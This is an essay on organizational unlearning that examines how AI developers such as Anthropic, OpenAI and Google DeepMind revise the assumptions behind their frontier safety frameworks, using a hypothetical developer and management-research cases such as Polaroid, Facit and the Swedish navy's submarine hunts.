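# Organizational unlearning and how AI developers retire outdated safety assumptions

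## Safety frameworks and what it means to unlearn

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reviewed the hopes behind its 2023 safety policy and listed the ones that had failed. One was that companies and governments would come to agree about the dangers as models reached predefined capability levels. Anthropic (2026) wrote that in practice it sometimes could not be sure whether its own models had reached such a level, and it rewrote the policy.

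Policies of this kind, called safety frameworks, state publicly which model abilities an AI developer would consider dangerous, how it tests for them, and what protections it will put in place when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed within months, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies.

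Every safety framework rests on beliefs that the developer could not check when writing it, about what models will be able to do, who will try to misuse them, which tests can be trusted, and how competitors will behave. A safety assumption is a belief on which a rule depends. Some of these assumptions have already failed, which is understandable given how models have changed. In 2023 people used language models mostly through chat windows, and the models now run code and operate computers by themselves. But once a company has built a belief into its rules, tests and staff habits, noticing that the belief is wrong does not remove it. Management researchers use the term *organizational unlearning* for deliberately discarding such a belief.

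### The parts of a framework

Suppose a developer called Tarn sells a chatbot that is good at biology, and Tarn worries that someone will use it to make a weapon.

Tarn starts with a *threat model*, an account of how the harm would come about. In it, a person with a biology degree and little laboratory experience tries to produce a known pathogen, gets stuck, and asks the chatbot what went wrong. This contains the safety assumption that the person to worry about is a beginner, which might be wrong. A well-funded team of trained scientists would need less help but could do far more with it. Anthropic now treats the two cases separately. The table of dangers in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one row for people with basic technical training who make weapons of a known type, and another for a team with millions of dollars that could use a model in place of one of the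 few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon.

The *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which Tarn promises stronger protection. Tarn sets it at the point where the chatbot significantly helps the beginner. If Tarn measures that help against whatever other chatbots can do this year, its model will hardly ever look dangerous, because the other chatbots are improving too. The large developers have mostly avoided this problem by fixing the comparison in the past. For its lower biological threshold, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, according to the text that METR reproduces. Google measures against a world without generative AI, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google raises security to level 2+*, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses as its example a world whose best models date from 2023. All three developers still assume that staff can look at a model and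 tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

To find out, Tarn runs an *evaluation*, a test for the dangerous ability. Every three months it asks its newest model and a group of virologists the same 200 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. If the model does worse than the virologists, Tarn concludes that it is below the threshold. Tarn is assuming that a model with a low score on written questions would be of little help in the laboratory, that its testers drew out the model's full ability, and that the results arrive before a stronger model makes them irrelevant.

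*Safeguards* are the measures that limit the harm. Tarn has a filter that screens questions and answers for dangerous biology. Tarn also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief with them could run the model without the filter. Tarn assumes that users cannot talk their way past the filter for long, and that any thief will come from outside the company.

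A *decision rule* connects the parts. Tarn's rule is that a model at or above the threshold does not go on sale until the safeguards work. This line may depend on more assumptions than any other in the policy, even though it sounds like the safest. One assumption is that the danger starts on the day of sale, although Tarn's own engineers may have used the model for months by then. Another is that waiting makes the world safer, which is doubtful if a competitor sells an equally able model with no filter. Anthropic's first policy had a stricter rule. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development as well as deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs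 sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. METR found that nine of the twelve companies had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development.

Almost none of these assumptions are written out in Tarn's policy. They are implicit in the choice of villain, the choice of exam and the timing of the rule. Unlike a rule, which usually has an owner and a review date, an unwritten assumption can fail without anyone being responsible for noticing. Real developers do write down some of their assumptions. Anthropic now openly states its worry that a developer who paused alone might leave the field to less careful ones, though it adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers one of the company's newest models, includes a section headed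 "Key assumptions" in its assessment of the risk that people lose control of the model.

### Learning, unlearning and forgetting

Tarn's exam is a *routine*, a repeated way of doing things that stores what an organization has learned. Someone at Tarn once worked out which questions to ask and how to mark the answers, so the testers no longer have to think about it. Routines are part of *organizational memory*, which is everything from an organization's past that it can still draw on. Tarn's includes the written policy, the exam, the filter's code, and what particular people remember about why the exam has 200 questions and who chose them. As Tarn's testers get more practice with the exam, it seems to work better compared with methods they have hardly tried, a problem known as the competency trap.

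In the 1970s, the American organizational scholars Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished between two ways an organization can correct itself. In *single-loop learning*, it improves its performance under a rule without changing the goals and assumptions behind the rule. In *double-loop learning*, it changes those goals and assumptions. Argyris illustrated the difference with a thermostat. It keeps a room at the set temperature, but a person has to ask whether that setting makes sense.

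Suppose Tarn's testers keep finishing late, so Tarn moves the exam from every three months to every six. This is single-loop learning, because Tarn has improved how it runs the exam but has not changed its beliefs about what the exam proves. Anthropic made nearly the same change in October 2024. Reviewing its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

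Suppose instead that Tarn's newest model beats the virologists, and Tarn pays for a trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory work with the chatbot's help. The trial gives no clear answer, and Tarn drops its belief that the exam could settle the matter. This is double-loop learning, and it is much more disruptive than a new date because it leaves the decision rule without a usable input. Tarn has to decide what other evidence counts, who weighs it, and what happens to a model while the evidence stays unclear.

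A single revision can contain both kinds of change. In its October 2024 update, Anthropic changed its test interval and also stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, instead requiring an affirmative argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it did this because predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted. The company gave up part of an assumption about what a fixed test can do, but still believed that staff could establish how far a model was from a threshold.

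Double-loop learning does not guarantee improvement. If the filter annoys paying customers, Tarn could also drop the belief that beginners are dangerous for that reason, which would equally change the assumptions behind a rule. Argyris and Schön's distinction describes how deep a change goes, but whether the change was right depends on the evidence for it.

Unlearning is the part of this process in which the organization drops the old belief or routine. Researchers disagree about whether it is a separate process or one side of learning, but the example shows why a separate word is useful. Tarn has learned something new but not yet unlearned the old belief if it publishes a policy under which the exam no longer decides anything, yet leaves the exam in the checklist that managers go through before a release. A pass still turns a box green, and a tired manager still reads green as safe.

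*Organizational forgetting* is the unintended loss of knowledge. Suppose the virologist who wrote Tarn's exam left out twenty questions because their answers were all over the internet and any model would have memorized them. The virologist then takes another job. A year later, a new tester who wants a longer exam finds the questions in an old folder and adds them. Nobody at Tarn decided that memorized answers were acceptable, but the company lost the reason for excluding the questions when the virologist left. To an outsider, forgetting and unlearning can look the same, since in both cases something is gone from the framework. A note of what the company dropped, and why, is often the only way to tell them apart.

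### The versions so far

| Developer and framework | Versions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (September 2023); 2.0 (October 2024); 2.1 (March 2025); 2.2 (May 2025); 3.0 (February 2026); 3.1 and 3.2 (April 2026); 3.3 (May 2026); 3.4 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | beta (December 2023); version 2 (April 2025); rewrite announced (August 2026) |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (May 2024); 2.0 (February 2025); 3.0 (September 2025); 3.1 (April 2026) |

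Version 3.4 was still the newest version on Anthropic's policy page when the company updated the page on December 2, 2026. Google's version 3.1 was still the latest in late September, according to Rijo. On August 18, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra, a model then in preparation, came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded under its existing framework that Astra had met that threshold. OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished replacement by early December.

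The number of safety framework versions a company has published is a poor measure of how much it has learned. Anthropic has published nine and OpenAI two, but Anthropic gives even small edits a new version number. It described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications. A small increase in the version number can also accompany an important change. Version 2.2 amended one footnote, and Anthropic called the revision minor, but the amended footnote established that the company's security standard did not have to stop a sophisticated employee from stealing.

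### What published text can show

A published framework is good evidence of what a company declared on a certain date, weaker evidence of what its staff believed, and even weaker evidence of what they did.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed whether it had followed its own policy. Besides the late tests, it listed three other lapses. Testers had replaced the tasks that the policy named for measuring a model's autonomy, though on one reading the policy itself should have been changed first. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best. In one domain, the tests could not establish the sixfold margin, measured in the scale of a model's training, that the policy required between a tested model and the threshold, so anyone who had read only the policy would have wrongly assumed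 that this margin had been confirmed. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, which may well be right, but it was assessing its own conduct.

The autonomy tests are a little different from the other cases because the testers thought the new tasks were better, so they seem to have learned something before the policy changed. Anthropic's practice has changed before its written policy more than once since then. In July 2026 it added a requirement to disclose when it removes passages from the public version of a risk report, its periodic account of how large the risks from its models are, and it noted that its previous report already did so. A bigger example came on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing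 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Two days later, the latest entry in the list of policy versions was still from July.

A framework's wording can also change for reasons that have little to do with what the developer believes. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so some sentences may have been added at a lawyer's request. Changelogs are more helpful than the text alone because the company gives its reasons in them, but it chooses which reasons to give, and even its summaries of the changes need checking. Rijo noticed that Google announced new "tracked" levels (a lower tier of warning) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its changelog for version 3.1, but defined only one in the document itself.

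The best check on a declared change is a later document in which the company had to apply it. In April 2026, outsiders could not have known whether Google would test models against the new lower tier. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon contains two separate assessments against that tier, one for weapons and one for loss of control, so by then the change had at least reached the people who write up the tests.

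## How past success keeps an outdated practice in place

Tarn, the imaginary chatbot developer, could have sensible reasons for keeping its biology exam long after someone had invented a better test. The testers know how to run it, it takes them a few days, and it has never caused trouble. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) reviews research on how organizations learn from experience and describes how reasons like these can keep an inferior procedure in use. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest, because an organization can get stuck with an inferior procedure by paying attention to its results, as most people would advise.

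### The competency trap

When people in an organization use a procedure, they get better at it. Their results improve, so they choose it again and get more practice. They remain less skilled at a superior procedure that they rarely use, so the inferior one gives better results whenever they compare the two. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. It arises because results depend on both a procedure's potential and its users' current skill, and comparing results does not separate the two. Their examples are the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine in cars.

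Some invented numbers show how strong the trap can be. Suppose a method's score after n uses is its ceiling × (1 − e^(−0.1n)), where the ceiling is the score a team would approach with unlimited practice. Each use closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Tarn's old method has a ceiling of 60 and scores 57 after 30 uses. The new method has a ceiling of 100, but the testers have never used it.

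| Uses of the new method so far | Score of the new method | Score of the old method after 30 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 57 |
| 4 | 33 | 57 |
| 8 | 55 | 57 |
| 9 | 59 | 57 |
| 20 | 86 | 57 |

A team that always picks the method with the best current score never tries the new one. It compares 0 with 57, picks the old method, and finds a slightly wider gap the next time. The new method would score higher after nine practice runs, but at one test every three months those runs would take more than two years. A team that switched would collect about 276 points over the nine runs, compared with about 521 from the old method. Its running total would not catch up until the 23rd run, more than five years after the switch.

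Levitt and March argue that an old procedure is unlikely to survive if the gap in potential is large. In the example, this depends on somebody trying the new procedure at least once. If its ceiling were 1,000, one practice run would raise its score to 95, but a team that looked only at current scores would see a zero and never make that run. The trap is less likely when people quickly become skilled at the new procedure. If skill grew three times as fast, Tarn would need three runs instead of nine. But quickly learning which procedure to prefer makes the trap more likely, because people settle on a favorite before giving the alternatives a fair trial.

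Targets can make an outdated practice harder to replace, because organizations distinguish success from failure more sharply than degrees of success. If Tarn's managers think 50 is good enough, a score of 57 gives them no reason to look for anything else. Tarn could still move to the new test by running it alongside the old one for two years, without basing any release on it, until the testers were good at it. But a project that costs money for two years without affecting any decisions is easy to cut.

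### Agreeing too quickly

The competency trap concerns one team and two methods. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses a computer simulation to study how a whole organization can settle on false or outdated beliefs.

The simulated world consists of 30 yes-or-no questions. An organization has 50 members, each equally likely to start out right, wrong or without an opinion on any question. It also has an "organizational code", an official view that resembles a company's policies and training materials and starts with no opinions. In every round, each member who disagrees with the code on a question switches to the code's answer with a fixed probability. The program also identifies the members who are right about more questions than the code, and tends to move the code toward the majority view among them. Members never check the answers, so mistakes spread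 as well. March ran each version 80 times to average out chance.

Eventually all the members and the code hold the same beliefs, some of them false, and nothing changes after that. March found that when members adopted the code quickly, the organization reached this point sooner and, on average, knew less when it got there. Adopting the code helps each member at first, since the code is more accurate than the average person. But the code can improve only by drawing on people who disagree with it, and fast learners stop disagreeing before the code has absorbed what they knew. Organizations did best when the code changed quickly and members changed slowly. But members have no personal reason to learn slowly, because in a mixed group the fast learners know more at any given moment, even though the slow learners supply most of the improvement.

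March then let the world change by giving each answer a 2% chance of flipping in every round, so about three answers changed every five rounds. Without staff turnover, the code became more accurate for a while and then declined until it was no better than guessing, because no member still held a different belief that could have corrected it. In another version, newcomers with random beliefs replaced about five of the 50 members each round, and the code stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, and helped only because a few of them happened to be right where the code was wrong. Recruits who already shared the organization's views would have helped much less.

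This complicates the story of how Tarn lost some knowledge when its virologist left. Turnover also greatly reduces the average member's knowledge in March's simulation. But a new virologist, who had not spent years hearing that the exam was reliable, might be the one to doubt it. The simulation also makes learning easier than it is in practice, because it is programmed to identify which members are right. A real safety team has to guess, at least about dangers that nobody has seen yet.

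### What successful learners overlook

Levinthal and March (1993) argue in *The Myopia of Learning* that learning makes organizations overlook distant times, distant places and failures.

Organizations neglect the long term because improving a familiar method brings visible results soon. Ford became so efficient at making the Model T that it had to shut down its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A. Improving a method can also take the place of replacing it. In Argyris and Schön's terms, successful single-loop learning removes the pressure for double-loop learning. If Tarn's testers rewrite a question whenever models find it too easy, the exam keeps working well enough that nobody asks whether written questions are the right kind of test.

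Levinthal and March use "distant places" to mean the larger system to which an organization belongs. A company that experiments bears the losses from its own failures, while its competitors can copy its successes. Each company therefore has a reason to let another go first, and if they all wait, there is nothing to copy. Tarn's laboratory trial with beginners has this problem. Tarn pays for the whole trial, but if it publishes the results, every other developer can use them for free.

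Organizations overlook failures partly because competent people have fewer of them. Promotion adds to this because companies promote people with good records, which usually reflect some luck as well as ability. Senior managers have therefore, on average, been luckier than they should expect to be in future. Levinthal and March conclude that such managers are likely to underestimate the risks they are taking.

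An organization can also change its methods too often. Levinthal and March describe a failure trap, in which an organization tries a new idea, finds it disappointing, and moves on to another before anyone has become good at the first. If Tarn adopted a new method every quarter, the formula above would give it a score of 0 every time. They think an organization can escape the competency trap if it rapidly raises its standards, or if people overestimate the benefits of experimenting.

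### When a better method starts badly

New methods can also do badly by chance. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that anyone who learns by repeating what has succeeded becomes biased against new and risky options, even if they don't dislike risk or change. This is called the hot stove effect. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* explains it with the example of a cat that burned itself on a hot stove and will not jump even on a cold one.

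The bias arises because people correct their overestimates more often than their underestimates. The book chapter *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) explains that someone who overrates a restaurant goes back and discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates it after one bad meal stays away and never finds out.

A second invented example shows how many teams this could mislead. The old method always scores 57. The new one needs no practice and scores 80 half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 60. Eight teams try it, and each keeps it as long as its own average so far is above 57. On the first try, about four of them will score 40 and give up. By the third try, about one more will have scored 80, 40 and 40, an average of 53, and will give up too. About five of the eight teams will then have gone back to the worse method because of evidence from their own trials.

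Occasional use does not fully solve the problem. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to learners who still choose an option they think inferior, but less often. According to Denrell and March, slower learning, less precise learning and poorer memory of past results all weaken the bias, but they also make people more likely to persist with methods that really are bad.

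How much this affects people in practice is less certain. In two experiments by Biele, Erev and Ert (*Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*), the payoffs of the options changed over time, and the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. I would hesitate to extend this result to companies, where going back to a disappointing method can require a new budget and another year.

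### Polaroid's digital cameras

In both of these mechanisms, an organization gives up on a better method because it has too little experience with it. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied Polaroid, which had the experience and still did not change. Polaroid made cameras that printed their own photographs. It set up a digital imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 it was spending more than 40% of its research budget on the field, according to Davies's MIT lecture slides on the case, *Technology and Strategy*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti writes that by 1993 the group had a working prototype of a megapixel camera for consumers, arguably the first of its kind.

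Polaroid sold its cameras at or below cost and made its profit on film. Its senior managers believed that the photography business could work only this way. Davies quotes one remark that "all the money is in the software [film]." The digital group disagreed, but the senior managers won, and the group had to turn to a digital X-ray machine, which failed. In *How Firms Adapt To Technology*, a Convergence interview, Tripsas explains that management would not sell a digital camera until it could produce an instant print, although people were happy to look at their pictures on a screen. Polaroid released its PDC-2000 digital camera in 1996 for roughly $3,000 to $5,000. In 1997 more than 90% of its revenue still came from established products, and in 2001 it declared bankruptcy.

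This is a single case, and people study it because the company failed. Imperial College London also describes Polaroid as a top seller of digital cameras by the late 1990s, and blames its decline on the business model. Still, the case adds to the idea of the competency trap. Polaroid's engineers had the new skill, but a belief about where profits came from, which had been correct for decades, determined what the company did with it. Tarn could likewise pay a team to build an excellent new test and gain little if the managers who approve releases still think of the exam as the real test.

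### Learning from quiet years

Polaroid's managers could at least look at sales figures. A company that tries to prevent disasters mostly gets silence, and silence is weak evidence.

Suppose Tarn considers it equally likely that its safeguards leave a 1% or a 5% chance of disaster each year. Ten years then pass without a disaster. The probability of that is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, if the yearly chance is 1%, and 0.95^10, or about 0.60, if it is 5%. Ten years without a disaster are therefore only about one and a half times as probable under the lower risk, and Tarn's even odds move only to about 60:40 in favor of the lower risk. Tarn would need about 72 years without a disaster to be 95% sure of the lower figure.

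The oldest safety framework is little more than three years old, and three years without an incident would move even odds to about 53:47. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. That is doubtful when a developer keeps replacing its models with more capable ones, because a year without an incident with one model is weak evidence about the risk from the next.

People tend to draw more confidence from an absence of accidents than it justifies. Levinthal and March give the example of nuclear power, where safety engineers so rarely experience a major accident that they probably overestimate their ability to prevent one. They infer this from how learning works, not from a survey of engineers. Levitt and March describe a related problem, superstitious learning, in which people are sure they have learned something but are wrong about which actions caused the outcome. When almost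 any routine would succeed, they credit the one they happen to be using. If nobody seriously tries to get weapons advice from Tarn's chatbot this year, a good filter and a bad one will produce the same clean record, and Tarn's staff may credit the filter. A long period without incidents can also make people comfortable with breaking their own rules, which sociologists call normalization of deviance.

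A company quickly notices when a safety test is too strict, because the sales team complains the same week that a harmless model is delayed. If a test is too lenient and passes a dangerous model, nothing may go wrong for years. A company that responds to the complaints it receives will gradually drop its strict tests and keep its lenient ones, even if everyone involved wants the models to be safe.

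Evaluations give results every few months, but testers mostly learn from them how to run the evaluation. They learn much less about whether a model with a low score is harmless, because that feedback would have to come from outside the evaluation. Testers can therefore become very skilled, and justifiably proud of it, without examining the assumption that a low score means a model is harmless.

One partial remedy is to study disasters that have not happened. Levitt and March discuss using hypothetical histories, accounts of events that might have occurred, to supplement rare experience. A threat model is much the same. Developers can write one without waiting for a catastrophe and discuss it without the disputes over blame and liability that make real accidents hard to learn from, although they can be wrong about what would have happened.

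### Three signs of a trap

If AI developers learn the way this research describes, a competency trap should show up in the documents they publish. The three signs below are predictions from research on other kinds of organizations, and each can have an innocent explanation.

One sign is that effort goes where tests and tools already exist. Levitt and March report that organizations most easily recall the routines they have used recently and often. Tarn, for example, might expand its biology exam from 200 questions to 400 while giving a single paragraph to theft by its own employees, for which it has no test. An outsider could look for this pattern by counting the tests for each danger in successive risk reports. Having more tests for biology proves little by itself, since biology may be the greatest danger, but it becomes suspicious if Tarn itself ranks employee theft higher.

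Saturated tests also stay in use. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The test remains attractive because it is cheap to run, the staff know it well, and its scores go back for years. It may still be useful as a quick check on a small, weak model. For its strongest models, Tarn can check whether any plausible score would change a decision. If every new model beats the virologists and Tarn still prints the result in each release report, it is probably keeping the exam out of habit.

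The hardest sign to spot is that the company describes new threats in terms of old ones. Levitt and March found that organizations hold on to their stories and beliefs despite considerable contrary evidence, and can change their daily routines without giving those beliefs up. Suppose Tarn's chatbot learns to order materials and operate laboratory equipment over the internet. Tarn adds this to its framework as a faster way for the beginner to get advice, and tests it with the same written questions. The framework still assumes that the threat comes from a beginner and that the dangerous step is asking questions. An outsider can check whether Tarn's account of the new threat includes any step that the existing tests would miss. If it includes none, the threat may be the old one in a new form, or Tarn may have described only the part it already knew how to test.

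## How organizations discard what they believed

Facit, a Swedish maker of office machines, employed 14,000 people in 1970 and made better and cheaper mechanical calculators than any other company. When electronic calculators appeared, its top managers saw them as the same kind of competition they had always faced and expected customers to switch slowly. The company had no way to collect information from people who bought electronic calculators, so nothing in its reports contradicted this view. Then demand for mechanical calculators collapsed. The managers closed the typewriter and furniture factories to save the calculator factories, and after two years of losses the board sold the company.

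*Organizations as Action Generators* (Starbuck, 1983) reports that Facit's new managers found customers wanted at least three times as many typewriters as the company could make, and its salespeople had been turning orders away. A subsidiary had already designed electronic calculators, but the old managers had declined to produce them. Facit had been in a competency trap, but it already had most of what it needed to get out, and it recovered in less than a year.

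William Starbuck, Bo Hedberg and Paul Nystrom studied several companies in crisis during the 1970s. Their paper *Camping on Seesaws* (1976), an early result of this work, recommends that organizations keep redesigning themselves. In a 1981 book chapter, Hedberg defined unlearning as discarding obsolete and misleading knowledge. Nystrom and Starbuck argued in 1984 that an organization must discover that its old ideas are inadequate and drop them before it can adopt new ones. Often this happens only when a crisis forces out the top managers.

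Starbuck later told Nguyen (2017), in *The journey of organizational unlearning*, that such managers stayed so long because many were in their fifties or sixties and knew they would probably never find another job of the same rank. They held on, sometimes hiding the company's condition with deceptive financial reports, while everyone else slowly lost confidence in them. Some companies used up so many resources in this period that they did not survive. Others did not change until outside investors took over.

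The evidence for this account is narrow. Starbuck (2017), in *Organizational learning and unlearning*, acknowledges that it comes from a small number of long case studies, and the companies in them were all in serious trouble. Companies that changed their beliefs without a crisis would not have been in the sample. The cases also don't show how often new managers make things worse. Facit's new managers were lucky that customers were already waiting to buy typewriters.

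### What counts as unlearning

Hedberg's definition assumes that the discarded knowledge was obsolete. Eric Tsang and Shaker Zahra dropped this assumption in 2008, when they defined organizational unlearning as discarding old routines to make way for new ones, if there are any. Under their definition, an organization can unlearn something true, or unlearn a routine without replacing it.

It seems safer to define "unlearning" without requiring that the discarded ideas be bad, because people usually judge a practice before they abandon it and often judge badly, as Starbuck told Nguyen. If the word meant only the removal of bad ideas, a company could make any deletion sound wise by calling it unlearning.

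In *Remembrance of things past*, de Holan and Phillips (2004) classified the ways organizations lose knowledge, drawing on a study of international alliances that included hotels in Cuba with foreign partners. An organization can accidentally lose established knowledge, as when Tarn's virologist left, or new knowledge that nobody has stored yet, as would happen if a contractor noticed a flaw in Tarn's biology exam and finished the contract without writing it down. An organization can also deliberately unlearn established knowledge or refuse to absorb something new, such as a partner's bad habits.

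De Holan and Phillips call all four forgetting, while other writers use that word only for accidental loss. Both accidental and deliberate loss can help or hurt an organization, according to *Managing Organizational Forgetting* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Tarn would benefit if everyone accidentally forgot a misleading rule of thumb, but it could hardly rely on that happening.

### From noticing a failure to keeping the old routine out

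Researchers divide unlearning into different stages. Sharma and Lenka, as summarized in RealKM's *An integrative framework of organizational unlearning*, describe a sequence of questioning, relinquishing and relearning. In Fiol and O'Connor's *Unlearning established organizational routines* (2017), something first destabilizes a routine. People then stop using it and try other behavior, and eventually they let go of the understanding behind it. Together, these accounts describe about five tasks: noticing a failure, doubting the belief behind it, suspending the routine, replacing it and preventing its return.

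Organizations learn less from noticing a failure when the old belief can explain it. From the mid-1970s, the Swedish navy searched for Soviet submarines off its coast dozens of times a year, dropping depth charges and grenades. Starbuck (1996), in *Unlearning Ineffective or Obsolete Technologies*, recounts that it never caught one this way. The only submarine it captured had run aground in 1981, when nobody was hunting it. The navy knew its results were poor, but a small country would expect to lose to a superpower, so each failed search fitted the belief that a submarine had been there and escaped.

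In July 1987 a seal expert, Tero Härkönen, suggested that the Swedish navy had spent almost three weeks attacking playful young seals. Navy officials replied that they had surrounded a foreign vessel with nets, and they continued the attack for another ten days. New underwater microphones, acquired in 1992, showed that swimming minks sounded like submarines, which disproved the assumption that those sounds meant a submarine was present. The defense chief announced the finding in February 1995. By then a different party governed Sweden and the Soviet Union no longer existed, which made the error easier to admit. The ministry still concluded that there had been five foreign submarine operations since 1981.

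Starbuck argues that people must doubt what they believe before they can unlearn it, and that experts can be among the slowest to doubt. Their income and standing depend on the existing method, and they have been trained in what to ignore. The Swedish sailors had learned that certain noises meant a submarine and that rising bubbles meant a diver, but nobody had taught them what a seal's bubbles looked like. Starbuck recommends that people treat current methods as experiments, because they have less at stake in an experiment and watch its results more carefully. He also recommends assuming that every dissenter is at least partly right, though he admits that a few are entirely wrong.

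An organization can investigate a failure and still keep the belief behind it. In 1964 the US Federal Power Commission stated that the North American power grid could cope with a nuclear attack. The next year, a relay at Niagara Falls wrongly sensed an overload and disconnected a line, and the failures that followed left New York City without power for 13 hours. Some engineers argued that tightly connected grids were inherently faulty, but the advocates of stronger connections won, and the power companies added automatic controls. A blackout in 1967 affected 13 million people, and New York lost power again in 1977. Each time the companies improved their procedures, which is single-loop learning. Starbuck considers this ineffective unlearning, although we cannot tell from the record whether a loosely connected grid would have done better.

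Suspending a routine means people stop relying on it, perhaps before they are sure it is wrong. strategy+business' *Help old habits die easier* summarizes a study by Klammer, Grisold and Gueldenberg, who interviewed staff at ten firms in 2016 and 2017. They found that daily work leaves little room for questioning a routine, and that a crisis is the most common trigger for doing so. The firms that tried to prompt this without a crisis gave people time away from normal procedures. One furniture maker sent employees to work in startups. A cheaper option for Tarn would be to forbid anyone to cite the biology exam in a release decision for three months. If managers could not reach a decision without it, Tarn would learn how much depended on the exam while it could still lift the ban.

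In Fiol and O'Connor's model, dropping an old routine overlaps with replacing it. Abandoning the routine leads people to try new behavior, which in turn helps them stay away from the old routine. This differs from the original claim that the old routine must go first. It also fits better with the competency trap, since a team that has already practiced the new test has less reason to go back to the old one.

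The old routine can return even after the new one works. Fiol and O'Connor expect relapses and advise leaders to respond by vividly reminding people of the old routine's drawbacks before turning again to the new one's attractions. Kluge and Gronau (2018), in *Intentional Forgetting in Organizations*, recommend removing the cues that remind people of the old routine. Obsolete knowledge stays in memory, but people stop recalling it if nothing prompts them. In a company, the prompts include forms, tools, teams and the tasks that used to come just before the old routine. At Tarn, the prompt is the exam's green box on the release checklist. A firm in the ten-company study had portraits of its retired founder hanging over the desks, and taking them down was the first step in getting people to work differently.

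Kluge and Gronau's advice is a proposal that extends laboratory findings about individual memory to organizations. It could also be taken too far, because if Tarn removed every trace of the exam, a new tester might invent it again.

Some organizations have to keep unlearning. In *Unlearning for Democratic Organizing*, Powell and Bartels (2026) studied four British worker cooperatives, each more than 20 years old with at least 50 members. Newcomers kept bringing habits from conventional companies, and long-standing members protected their own "sacred cows", so the cooperatives had to keep reviewing how they worked. In March's simulation, newcomers were useful because some of them disagreed with the official view, but newcomers can also bring back a practice that the organization has just dropped.

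### The case against the concept

Some researchers think all of this describes ordinary learning. In *Forget unlearning*, Howells and Scholderer (2016) re-examined the psychology experiments that Hedberg had cited in 1981 as evidence that people discard old knowledge before acquiring new knowledge and that managers could bring this about. Howells and Scholderer found that the experiments supported neither claim. As Kluge and Gronau explain, the experiments were about extinction, in which a learned response fades once nothing reinforces it. In some of them, people memorized pairs of items, a task very different from changing a company's strategy.

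Howells and Scholderer then reread a selection of highly cited studies that claimed to have found unlearning in organizations, and concluded that none had. The studies typically showed people who encountered new facts, adopted a new understanding and set the old one aside without deleting it. Howells and Scholderer call this theory-change. When people abandon a practice, researchers can call it "discard of practice". If these terms cover every case, "unlearning" only adds the suggestion of a separate process that nobody has observed.

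Tsang (2017), in *How the concept of organizational unlearning contributes to studies of learning organizations*, replied that his critics had seriously miscited one of his papers, and that research on organizational learning has many of the same faults. The second point may be true, but it does little to defend the concept of unlearning. His better argument comes from his research on joint ventures in China, some of which acquire an existing business along with its staff and their habits. The new owners have to get rid of existing routines, which is a different task from teaching new ones. In *Stop eulogizing, complicating or straitjacketing the concept of organizational unlearning, please* (2017), Tsang also complained that fellow supporters of the concept were overpraising and overcomplicating a simple idea.

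Starbuck conceded more, telling Nguyen that he did not want to defend Hedberg's chapter, because he had disagreed with its psychology from the start. He thought that individuals could record new knowledge on top of old. But he objected that Howells and Scholderer had treated organizations as if they were people. Organizations keep knowledge in manuals, machines, job descriptions and training courses, and someone has to deal with each of these. He used "unlearning" to mean acts such as selling equipment, ending a training program, destroying a manual or giving less influence to people whose expertise is out of date.

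Howells and Scholderer seem to be right that people don't always have to discard old knowledge before they can learn something new. Tarn's testers can learn a second test while they still remember the first. But in an organization, adopting a new practice and removing an old one are separate jobs, often with separate budgets, and a company can finish the first and neglect the second. The second job could be called "discard of practice" just as well as "unlearning". An outsider can check whether a company has discarded a belief by looking for any form, test or approval step that still works as if the belief were true.

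### What the measurements show

Few researchers have tried to measure unlearning. *Unlearning and forgetting in organizations* (Klammer and Gueldenberg, 2018) reviewed 63 works and concluded that the field still needed robust evidence. Ali Akgün and colleagues, who study teams that develop new products, have made the most persistent attempt. In *Organizational unlearning as changes in beliefs and routines in organizations* (2007), they argue that researchers can measure unlearning by how far a group's beliefs and routines have changed together.

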